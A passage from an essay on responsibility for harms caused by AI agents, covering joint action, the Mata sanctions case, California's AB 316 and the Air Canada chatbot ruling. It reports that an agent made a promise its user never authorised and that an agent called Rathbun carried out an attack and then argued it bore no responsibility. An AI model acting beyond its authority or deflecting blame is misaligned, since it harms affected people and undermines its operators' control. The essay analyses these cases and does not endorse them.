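In joint action, there is also usually someone else to blame. Blomberg's conditions for responsibility include the ability to feel and understand guilt and indignation. He says the conditions are together sufficient and that some may not be necessary, but an AI agent without that ability might be no more responsible than Stringer's gun. The joint reading would then leave only the human to answer for the result. This seems harsh on Heyneman, who would have to answer for a promise he never authorised.

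It is less harsh if we separate blame from liability. On Blomberg's view, blame is not a fixed amount that the parties divide. Omar's guilt doesn't reduce Stringer's, so a partner's inability to be guilty shouldn't increase anyone else's. Heyneman is to blame for whatever carelessness he showed and no more. But he may be the only one in the conversation who can apologise to the organisers or pay them.

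The opposite worry is that calling the AI a partner gives the human an excuse. Strasser and Wilby suggest that people might bear less responsibility when a machine acts too fast for them to intervene or does things they can't predict. This is partly right, since people can't be blamed for failing to stop something they had no chance to stop. But someone who knows that an agent is fast and unpredictable has a reason to limit it before starting it. The excuse is therefore stronger for someone who took reasonable precautions and was still surprised than for someone who took none.

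Rathbun made its own argument in a comment that Shambaugh quotes but warns seems confused. The agent objected to the claim that "the operator is responsible", arguing that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas it could only operate within the parameters it was given. But if someone else set the parameters, that is a reason to look more closely at whoever set them. The operator could also have switched the agent off, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

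*Mata* suggests that relying on a partner is a weak excuse even when the partner can answer for himself. LoDuca said that he had trusted Schwartz's work, but Castel considered each lawyer's conduct separately and found that both had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had sworn to the contents of a filing without checking any of the cases it cited, and had later lied to the court about being on vacation. Court rules require lawyers to check what they file, whoever or whatever helped write it.

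### California's rule

In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", under *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law that added this rule, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The legislature was acting pre-emptively. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence, but it describes one who tried it in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the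 airline to pay him $812.02.

Supporters argued that those who profit from AI should bear its risks, and that companies take more care when they can't shift the blame to a machine. The technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. That concern was reasonable given the bill's text in June 2025, but amendments on 2 September clarified the point (California Legislature, 2025). The law now expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

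The law therefore only prevents a defendant from using an AI agent's autonomy as a defence, without settling whether the agent can act on its own. A defendant can still argue that the harm came about in a way nobody could have foreseen, which is close to a claim of deviant causation. If the Davos organisers sued Heyneman in California for their losses, he couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but he could say that he never authorised the sponsorship and that the company behind the tool should have required his approval.

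The California Civil Code allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", so a defendant might try Air Canada's argument again by claiming that the AI agent is such an entity. A court would probably reject this claim, because accepting it would restore the excuse that the law was written to exclude.
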